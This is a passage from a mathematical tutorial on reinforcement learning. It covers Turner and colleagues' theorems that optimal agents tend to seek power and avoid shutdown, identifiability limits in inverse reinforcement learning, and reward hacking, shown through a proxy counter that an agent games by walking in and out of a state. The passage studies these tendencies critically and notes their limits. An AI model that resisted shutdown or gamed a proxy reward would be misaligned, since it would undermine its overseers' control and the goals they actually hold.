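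An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first side is strictly larger for at least as many members as the second is. The paper describes this as a vote among the members. Since a distribution can put all its weight on a single reward function, the definition covers individual reward functions as well as uncertainty about them. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the definition reduces to an ordinary inequality.

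This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. Suppose that one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the others have none, and compare the POWER of L1 and R1. L1 has more POWER when the reward is in L1 or L2, R1 has more when it is in R1 or R2, and the two are equal in the other four permutations, so the result is a tie. Now suppose that one state has a penalty of 1 instead. An agent in R1 can avoid any penalty by choosing its room. An agent in L1 can avoid a penalty in L2 by staying put, but it cannot avoid a penalty in L1, because L2 always leads back there. R1 therefore has more POWER in one permutation, and L1 has more in none.

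### Why the larger set cannot lose the vote

Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are finite sets of visit distributions and that $Y$ contains a relabelled copy of $X$, meaning that for some permutation $\phi$ of the states, every element of $\phi X$ is in $Y$. Turner and colleagues also require $\phi$ to be an involution, which swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice changes nothing. In the case study, $\phi$ swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2.

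Write $h_X(r)$ for the best value in $X$ under the reward function $r$, and suppose that $r$ favours the smaller set, so $h_X(r) > h_Y(r)$. Then

$$h_Y(\phi r) \;\geq\; h_{\phi X}(\phi r) \;=\; h_X(r) \;>\; h_Y(r) \;\geq\; h_{\phi X}(r) \;=\; h_X(\phi r).$$

Both "$\geq$" signs hold because $Y$ contains $\phi X$, so the maximum over $Y$ is at least as large as the maximum over $\phi X$. Both equalities hold because relabelling the states and rewards together changes no values, and the last equality also relies on $\phi$ being its own inverse. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption. Comparing the two ends shows that the permuted reward function $\phi r$ favours $Y$.

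Every reward function that favours $X$ therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours $Y$. No two reward functions share a partner, since $\phi$ is reversible, so at least as many members of the orbit favour $Y$ as favour $X$, which completes the proof. For example, a reward function that gives 1 in both L1 and L2 favours the left, and its partner, which gives 1 in both R1 and R2, favours the right.

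The proof for POWER is the same, except that it uses expectations over a distribution instead of single values. Showing that an action is optimal takes more care, because the agent may have options outside $X$ and $Y$. The relabelling must leave those options unchanged, and this requirement is the reason for most of the side conditions in the theorems.

The argument uses the geometry in two places. First, $Y$ only needs to contain copies of the vertices of $X$, because a linear function always reaches its maximum at a vertex. Second, if $Y$ has a vertex beyond these copies, the vote is not always a tie, because that vertex is the unique optimum throughout a normal cone with positive volume. The chain of inequalities uses only the relabelling, and Turner later extended it, under the name retargetability, to decision procedures that do not maximise anything.

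### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to a choice between two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in a state $s$. It assumes that the visit distributions of policies that take $a$ in $s$ contain a relabelled copy of those of policies that take $a'$. It has two conclusions, each with its own condition, and both hold for every discount rate:

- If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$ for most reward distributions.
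- If the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) in $s$, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most reward distributions.

If $a$ also allows a non-dominated visit distribution that is not in the copy, the reverse statements are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The case study meets all the conditions. Four visit distributions begin by going left, and six by going right. Swapping the hallways along with the rooms turns the four on the left into four of the six on the right. One of the other two, which enters R2 directly and stays there, is non-dominated because it is the unique optimum when only R2 has a reward. Going right therefore tends to be optimal and tends to seek POWER compared with going left.

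Turner gives an example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Before a shopping trip, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift, or phone the same friend and end the friendship. If you end the friendship, you can still do everything except get a lift, so your remaining options are a copy of part of what you had. The theorem requires an exact copy, a condition Turner calls "pretty delicate". One extra step on one side, or a slightly different transition probability, can stop the theorem from applying. Turner suspected that a weaker conclusion would hold despite small mismatches but had not proved one.

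### Average reward and shutdown

The requirement is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward per step, because only its long-run behaviour matters. As the discount rate approaches 1, each policy's rescaled visit distribution approaches a recurrent state distribution, which is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. In the case study, the agent can end up in T, L1, R1 or R2, or alternate between the rooms on either side. The hallways have zero weight in these distributions, however long they are.

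Theorem 6.13 compares two sets, $D$ and $D'$, of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from $s$. Suppose that $D$ contains a relabelled copy of $D'$, and that the non-dominated distributions outside both sets share no states with the distributions in either set. Then for most reward distributions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in $D$ as in $D'$. If $D$ also contains a non-dominated distribution outside the copy of $D'$, the same claim with $D$ and $D'$ swapped is false.

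Corollary 6.14 is the special case that matters for shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach two different states, $x$ and $y$, with certainty and stay in either forever. Let $D'$ contain only "end up in $x$", and let $D$ contain every other long-run outcome. Swapping $x$ and $y$ turns the one element of $D'$ into an element of $D$, and since the two sets cover every long-run outcome, the swap can't affect any outcome outside them. So for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than $x$ is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in $x$. The reverse is false if there is a third state in which the agent could stay.

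Let $x$ be a terminal state that represents shutdown. An agent that enters $x$ can never leave, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must avoid it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown whenever the agent can end up elsewhere. In the case study with independent uniform rewards, the chance that T is the best long-run outcome is about 24%, compared with 29% for the left side and 47% for the right.

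The imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. In the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner describes a position in noughts and crosses where one move keeps the game going and can lead to five final positions, while every other move ends the game. Suppose each final position's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, regardless of who wins. If the agent cares enough about the future, continuing is optimal for 50% of reward functions and each game-ending move for only 10%.

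These counts depend on which final states the model treats as different. Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, assuming that the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the board, so different games end in different terminal states. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asks what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replies that average-optimal policies would then have no general preference for staying alive. If all policies end in the same state, they all have the same average reward. Filan objects that this makes far-sighted agents a poor model of what a clever player would do. Turner agrees and suggests using a discount rate close to 1 instead.

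Only part of the result carries over to such discount rates. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for the chance that an action is optimal. It also shows that two states that can reach each other in one step have nearly equal POWER when the agent is patient. Large losses of POWER therefore come from steps that are hard to reverse, such as shutdown.

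### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action can be optimal for most reward functions even if it leads to less POWER than the alternative. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, for a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action that leads to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

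Three rooms in a row, with doors that open only forwards, give the same numbers. The agent can stay in any room, and it can enter at the first room or the second. It can settle in any of three rooms if it enters at the first, but only two if it enters at the second. The first entrance is worth using only if the first room is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise it wastes a step. In the AXRP interview, Turner gives the example of a person whose teleporter already reaches every place on Earth but one. Upgrading the teleporter would increase that person's power, but for most destinations it would waste time.

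The gap arises because POWER measures the size of a polytope, while the chance that an action is optimal depends on the normal cones of the vertices it leads to. The polytope for the first room contains the polytope for the second, so it extends at least as far in every direction and has greater POWER, but the first entrance gains only one vertex.

If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action with the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Without this separation, Theorem 6.13 predicts where an agent tends to end up but not how it gets there. By Corollary 6.14, for instance, a household robot tends not to idle forever in one particular spot, though it may pass through that spot many times.

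### The limits the authors give

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, and they do not claim to have proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They point out that most real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness in the environment can also destroy the exact symmetry that the theorems need. The paper leaves open when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others, which is the outcome people worry about.

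POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. By this measure, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning number. The paper therefore defines a second version of POWER based on the policies the agent would actually use. In its example, the agent has a huge number of actions. One branch leads to two outcomes, each produced by half the actions. The other leads to three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. An optimal agent has more POWER on the branch with three outcomes. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare outcomes, so under the second definition it has more POWER on the branch with two.

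The votes also give every permutation of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards. Critics have taken this and related objections further, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem cannot support predictions of catastrophe. Turner has also become more critical of the work. In a May 2023 note at the top of the blog post, he describes it as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of rewards in reinforcement learning.

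### Counting permutations or measuring cones

We can also define "most" by choosing a distribution over reward functions and measuring the normal cones under it. In the two-state triangle, if the rewards of the four state-action pairs are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero, all directions in the space of rewards are equally likely. The normal cone at a vertex of a triangle has an angle of 180 degrees minus the interior angle, so sharper corners are optimal more often.

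| Vertex | Behaviour | Interior angle | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay in state 1 | 29.2° | 41.9% |
| B | move to state 2 and stay | 77.4° | 28.5% |
| C | alternate | 73.4° | 29.6% |

Staying in state 1 is optimal more often than any other single option, but leaving it is optimal about 58% of the time because B and C both start by leaving.

The relabelling argument gives no result here because A has the shares (1, 0, 0, 0), while B and C each divide their time between two pairs, so no permutation turns A into either of them. Whether most permutations favour staying or leaving depends on the rewards. If one pair has a reward of 1 and the others have none, leaving is better under three permutations and staying under one. If the four rewards are 0, 6, 9 and 10, staying is better under 14 and leaving under 10. An agent at A collects a single reward forever, while B and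 C average two. When most rewards are high and one is very low, an average of two is less likely than a single reward to be close to the highest.

Turner describes the same effect in the blog post, using a choice between a dead end and a state from which the agent can still move on. If the reward distribution is skewed towards high values, going to the dead end can be optimal for about 91% of reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies decision trees instead of MDPs and finds that, in many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the options. In those situations, instrumental convergence does not help predict what the agent will do.

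The theorem applies to the triangle once the agent maximises average reward. B then spends all its time on "2 stay", just as A spends all its time on "1 stay", so swapping these two pairs turns A into B. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 6, 9 and 10 to the four pairs, 14 now favour leaving and 10 favour staying. By the theorem, at least as many assignments favour leaving as staying for any other set of rewards. Under the Gaussian distribution, the share of reward functions for which leaving is optimal rises to about 65%.

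Measuring cones thus gives a number even without symmetry, but the number depends on how we model the rewards. If the Gaussian rewards belong to states instead of state-action pairs, C is never the unique optimum. A is then best when state 1 has the higher reward, and B is best when state 2 does. The chance that leaving is optimal falls from 58% to exactly 50% for the same discounted agent in the same environment.

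## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

The theorems on power-seeking describe what an optimal agent would do given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the costs that an optimal controller minimises. In alignment, the hope is that a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, without anyone having to write it as a formula.

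Identifiability is how far unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function. Even an observer who knew a policy exactly could not work out a unique reward function from it, for two reasons. Some changes to the reward add the same amount to every policy's score, so they never affect a choice between policies. Also, an agent that always takes its best option reveals which option is best but not by how much.

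### Potential shaping

To find the changes that affect every policy equally, choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential. Multiply each state's flow equation by that state's potential, add the equations up, and move everything that involves $\eta$ to one side:

$$\sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\Big[\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\Big] = -(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,\Phi(s).$$

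The expression in square brackets assigns a number to each state-action pair, so it is a reward function, and the left side is its score. The right side depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Adding the bracketed function to any reward therefore changes every policy's score by the same amount. Adding the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracting the potential of the current one is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

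Counting dimensions shows that no other changes have this property. The space of reward functions has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ dimensions. A reward function gives all policies the same score exactly when it is perpendicular to every direction within the polytope. If the agent can reach every state, the polytope has dimension $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, so these reward functions form a space of $|\mathcal{S}|$ dimensions. The shaping vectors also form a space of $|\mathcal{S}|$ dimensions, because each state has one potential and different potentials give different shaping vectors when $\gamma$ is below 1. Shaping therefore produces every reward function that scores all policies equally.

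In the two-state example, let state 1 have potential 0 and state 2 have potential 1. Staying in state 1 gets 0, switching out of it gets 1/2, staying in state 2 gets $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$, and switching out of state 2 gets −1. The shaping vector is $(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -1)$, and its scores at the three vertices are

$$A: 0, \qquad B: \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0, \qquad C: \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\cdot 1 = 0.$$

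The common score is zero because the agent starts in state 1, which has zero potential. Giving both states the same potential instead adds a constant to every reward. These two changes span the two dimensions missing from the plot of the normal fan, so neither moves a reward function in the $(b,c)$ plane.

The derivation used the flow equations but not the requirement that shares be non-negative. Potential shaping therefore depends only on the flat space that contains the polytope, not on the polytope's corners.

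Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one is a shaped, positively scaled version of the other. If rewards may depend on the next state, the two can also differ by what Skalse and Abate call redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. For the triangle, the ranking depends only on the direction of the point $(b,c)$ from the origin.

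### What an optimal policy reveals

Suppose we watch an agent go to state 2 and stay there, and we know that this is optimal. The reward function must then lie in the normal cone of B, which means that

$$r_2 + r_3 \geq 2r_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3r_3 \geq r_2 + 2r_4 .$$

Under the Gaussian distribution of the last section, 28.5% of reward functions satisfy both inequalities.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the general version in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced IRL, for rewards that depend only on the state. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ for the matrix under action $a$. The policy's values are $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to more valuable next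 states on average:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the inequality must hold in every state. For the agent that goes to state 2 and stays, these conditions reduce to one: state 2's reward is at least as high as state 1's.

Each of these inequalities compares a linear function of $R$ with zero, so $R = 0$ always satisfies them. Under zero reward every policy is optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. To address this, Ng and Russell used linear programming to pick the reward function that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but preferring a wide margin is a convention that the data do not support. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the objection that such methods require the demonstration to outperform every alternative by a fixed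 margin.

The zero reward also drops out if the agent is known to take every optimal action some of the time. It then fits only an agent that takes every action. Under this assumption, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the reward functions that fit. In terms of the gaps from the dynamic-programming proof, they are the functions

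$$R(s,a) = \psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s') - g(s,a),$$

where $\psi$ is any function of the state, and the gap $g$ is zero for the actions the agent takes and positive for the rest. The first two terms are potential shaping with potential $-\psi$. The observer therefore does not know the $|\mathcal{S}|$ potentials or the size of any positive gap.

The missing gaps matter if the learner later has to choose between imperfect policies. Let $g_1$ be the gap for staying in state 1 and $g_4$ the gap for switching out of state 2. Vertex A loses $g_1$ relative to B, and vertex C loses $g_4/3$. Watching an agent at B cannot show whether A or C is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour can always leave the ranking of policies undetermined in this way, except when there is one state and two actions.

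Rewards are even harder to infer in states that the agent avoids. If the agent stays in state 1 forever, its behaviour constrains the rewards in state 2 only by implying that going there would not have increased its total reward.

### Why mistakes are informative

Most IRL methods assume the demonstrator is noisy. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The odds of the best action against another are $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is the other action's gap. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore calculate every gap from how often the agent makes each mistake. In the two-state example with a reward of 1 for every action in state 2, the inferior action in each state has a gap of 1/2, and an agent with $\beta = 2$ chooses it 27% of the time.

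A maximum-entropy agent is noisy for a different reason. It maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for the randomness of its choices. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

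This has the same form as the formula for optimal agents, with the known quantity $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in place of the unknown gap. Only $v$ remains free, with one number for each state.

Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies both identify the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to earlier work in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result from finite MDPs to general state and action spaces. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out the modified form of shaping needed for agents that do not discount exponentially.

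When an algorithm fits a reward to such data, the ambiguity makes its objective flat in some directions, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. An extra condition can select a single answer. For instance, only one $v$ is possible if a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. But this helps only if such a policy exists.

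Setting $v = 0$ gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which rewards the agent for doing what the demonstrator did. For example, the two-state agent with a reward of 1 in state 2 and $\lambda = 1/2$ happens to behave exactly like the Boltzmann-rational agent above, going to state 2 or staying there 73% of the time. The imitation reward is −0.16 for these common actions and −0.66 for the rare ones. It fits the behaviour perfectly and ranks every policy correctly, but it doesn't show that the agent's original reward was for being in state 2.

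### Comparing trajectories

Instead of demonstrating a task, people can compare two recorded trajectories and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues determine what unlimited comparisons of this kind would reveal about the reward function. They model a noisy judge as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are $\beta$ times the difference between their returns. The table excludes transitions that can never occur.

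| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing all optimal actions | the potentials, the division of reward among possible next states, and the size of every positive gap |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | the potentials and the division of reward among possible next states |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | potentials that are zero in every starting state |
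| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | potentials that are equal in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards |

Fragments reveal more than full trajectories because shaping changes a fragment's return by an amount that depends on where the fragment ends. Over an infinite trajectory, discounting shrinks this end term to zero. In the two-state example, shaping by $(0,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-1)$ leaves the return of every full trajectory from state 1 unchanged but adds $\tfrac12$ to the return of the fragment with a single switch out of state 1. A judge who compares single steps with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, reveals each reward directly.

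A noisy judge is more informative than a perfect one. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the returns, which may not determine the best policy when transitions are random. Suppose one action leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, and another always leads to a middling outcome. Knowing that good beats middling and middling beats bad is not enough to tell which action is better. The frequency of a noisy judge's mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are, and therefore which action is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on asking about each pair many times.

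If neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them always leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone. But within a single environment, most sources are ambiguous in similar ways, so it may help to collect data in several environments.

### Deadlines and second environments

A fixed deadline can eliminate the potentials. Suppose the two-state agent maximises entropy-regularised reward over exactly two steps, and we know it cares about nothing after that. Its choice at the second step in each state reveals the difference between the rewards of the two actions there. Its choice at the first step, in state 1, then reveals how much more it values being in state 2 than in state 1 for the last step. Together, these choices determine all four rewards up to a common constant.

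Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for maximum-entropy agents with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps. They draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another, and assume every point can be reached from every other. With enough steps, behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is makes the graph aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze to let the mouse stand still.

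The condition does not extend to random transitions. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, the agent cannot influence where it goes, so it will choose its actions uniformly at random even if one state is worth 10 more than all the others.

Without a deadline, a second environment can do the same work. Each environment leaves its own set of shaping vectors undetermined, and the only changes that stay hidden are those that lie in both sets. Suppose we observe the two-state agent at a discount rate of 1/2, and again at 0.9 with the same reward function. The shaping vectors for potentials 0 and 1 are

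$$(0,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0,\ 0.9,\ -0.1,\ -1).$$

A hidden change must be a multiple of the first vector plus a constant, and also a multiple of the second vector plus a constant. The first entries show that the two constants are equal, and the last entries show that the two multipliers are equal. The second entries then differ unless the multiplier is zero, so the only hidden changes are constants.

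Cao and colleagues prove this for any two environments that differ in their transitions or discount rates, provided that no pair of non-constant potentials, one for each environment, produces the same shaping vector. Equating the two shaping vectors gives $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ equations in $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns, so two environments are usually enough if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the converse, that identification fails whenever shaping by one potential in the first environment matches shaping by another in the second.

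If an agent is exactly optimal, its behaviour in each environment restricts the reward function to a cone, and the intersection of these cones shrinks as environments are added. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing the agent in suitably chosen environments can identify, up to a scale and a constant, a reward that depends only on the state.

These results assume exact knowledge of the policies and the environments. If the second discount rate were 0.51, the two shaping vectors would be almost parallel, and a tiny error in the estimated policies could cause a large error in the inferred reward. Not knowing the discount rates is worse. In a small test domain with two demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every pair of assumed discount rates, some reward function reproduced both policies. About 40% of these reward functions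 generalised poorly to new tasks.

### Why a good reward can fail elsewhere

A learner that stays in the environment where it observed the demonstrator does not need to identify the potential, since every shaped reward ranks the policies identically there. The choice of potential can matter when the environment changes, and such changes are often the reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour.

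If the two actions in the two-state example swap their effects, "switch" keeps the agent in its current state and "stay" moves it. Someone who wants to be in state 2 should now choose "stay" in state 1, but the imitation reward still gives −0.16 for "switch" there and −0.66 for "stay". An agent that maximises this reward will choose "switch" in state 1 and never leave, which is the worst possible outcome for the demonstrator.

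Much smaller changes can also cause failure. If a reward shaped for discount rate $\gamma_1$ is used at rate $\gamma_2$, the shaping term splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed part does not change which policies are optimal at the new rate, but the last term adds a reward for entering $s'$. For example, shaping the true reward of 1 in state 2 at rate 0.5, with a potential of 1000 in state 2, gives $(0, 500, -499, -999)$. This is equivalent to the true reward at rate 0.5, but at rate 0.51 it adds a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in state 2, so the best policy is to stay in state 1.

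New transition probabilities have a similar effect, which is stronger if rewards depend on the next state. In the original environment, trying to stay in state 1 never leads to state 2, so behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward for that transition. If the floor becomes slippery and the agent sometimes slides into state 2 when it tries to stay, it has to use a learnt reward for that transition that could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, the learnt reward can have any expected value.

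Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error with a distance between reward functions. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution by projecting each reward onto the directions of the occupancy polytope, scale the results to length 1, and take half the distance between them. Rewards with the same ranking of policies are at distance 0, and rewards with opposite rankings are at distance 1. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, two rewards that the original behaviour could not distinguish can be at distance 1. The same holds for any change in the discount rate, unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes.

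These are worst cases. The example with a small change in discount rate needed a potential a thousand times the size of the true reward, and a learning algorithm biased toward small rewards would not select it. If the potentials are bounded, the leftover term goes to zero as the two discount rates approach each other. The imitation reward is a more realistic concern, because it is small and simple and fits perfectly. Learning from more environments may also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when they do not fully identify the reward.

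### Wrong models of the demonstrator

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns a reward function into behaviour. Real people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational, so any model of their behaviour is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model still let the observer infer a reward function that ranks policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies.

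Getting the amount of noise wrong doesn't change the inferred ranking. Suppose the demonstrator's true $\beta$ is 2 but the observer assumes 1. The observer sees a mistake 27% of the time and infers a gap of 1 instead of 1/2. All the gaps double, which only rescales the reward. For both Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, a wrong $\beta$ is the only kind of error that always preserves the ranking.

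If we need only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error in its assumptions about the demonstrator. It recovers the optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error in that assumption.

Small errors about the discount rate or the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the demonstrator discounts at $\gamma_2$ and a Boltzmann-rational observer assumes $\gamma_1$, then, up to shaping, the observer infers the true reward plus $(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)$ times the expected optimal value of the next state. An observer who underestimates the demonstrator's patience therefore mistakes actions that lead to later reward for actions that are rewarding in themselves. The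 extra term is small if the states have similar values, but it has no general bound. Skalse and Abate prove that however close the assumed discount rate is to the true rate, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it. At a distance of 0.5, the two projected rewards are 60 degrees apart. The same result holds for errors in the transition probabilities, however small.

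Observers are likely to make these mistakes. Researchers often choose the discount rate arbitrarily, and it is hard to infer from a policy which rate produced it. Behavioural studies also suggest that people do not discount at a constant rate.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and state 2 has a reward of either 0.01 or −0.01. The Boltzmann-rational agent moves to state 2 with probability 50.25% in the first case and 49.75% in the second, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem, but they note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. Demonstrators are rarely this close to indifferent, and one could exclude such cases by assuming a minimum size for the reward.

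Some evidence suggests that the worst cases are not typical. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested IRL with several models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that Chan's group found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors fell as the model improved.

### When the model must be inferred too

An observer might try to learn the model of the demonstrator from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that this cannot work without further assumptions. Call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy the planner. Any deterministic policy is compatible with at least three explanations:

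- The agent maximises a reward that pays 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other.
- The agent minimises the negative of that reward.
- The agent has no preferences and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.

A preference for simplicity cannot reliably rule out these three explanations. A program that contains the true planner and the true reward can compute the policy, and a few more lines turn it into a program for any of the three. They are therefore at most slightly more complex than the truth. They may well be simpler, because they need not separate a person's values from their biases.

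This argument does not use the polytope. It does not require linear rewards, and it would apply equally to behaviour that no MDP describes. The ambiguity is also more severe. If the planner is known to maximise reward, an agent's behaviour at vertex B implies that its reward lies in B's normal cone. If the agent might instead be minimising, the reward could also lie in the opposite cone, so the observer cannot distinguish what the agent wants from what it wants to avoid. Observing more environments does not help, because an agent that maximises $R$ in all of them behaves exactly like one that minimises $-R$ in all of them.

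The argument does not rule out using assumptions that come from outside the behaviour, such as that people usually achieve what they want in simple situations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such assumptions are unavoidable. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried a related approach, learning the demonstrator's biases and reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that they ran into significant practical difficulties.

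## Why imperfect reward functions fail when optimised

A reward function inferred from behaviour or written by hand usually only approximates what people want, which makes it a proxy for a true reward function that nobody has written down. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose the designers of the two-state agent want it to spend time in state 2, so the true reward is 1 for every action there. They cannot see where the agent is, but a sensor counts each time it enters state 2. The proxy reward is therefore 1 for switching out of state 1 and 0 for everything else.

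| Vertex | Behaviour | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | move to state 2 and stay | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | alternate | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Moving from A to either of the other vertices improves both scores, but repeatedly walking in and out gives the highest count.

### Unhackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

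$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy either raises the true reward or leaves it unchanged. The door counter is hackable because of B and C.

A pair of reward functions is trivially unhackable if both rank all policies identically, or if one gives every policy the same return. The main theorem is that no other pairs are unhackable when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a set in which any sufficiently small change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in that set.

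The proof first replaces policies with their occupancy measures, which are points in the polytope. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every reachable state. Small changes in its occupancy measure therefore produce only small changes in the policy recovered from that measure. This means we can move a small distance from the policy's occupancy measure in any direction within the polytope's flat space, and the resulting point will still be the occupancy measure of a policy in the open set.

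Now let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the projections of the two reward functions onto the directions within the polytope. Neither is zero, because neither function is constant. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them, suppose it is not zero, and take a small step in the direction $v = r_1/\|r_1\| - r_2/\|r_2\|$. Then

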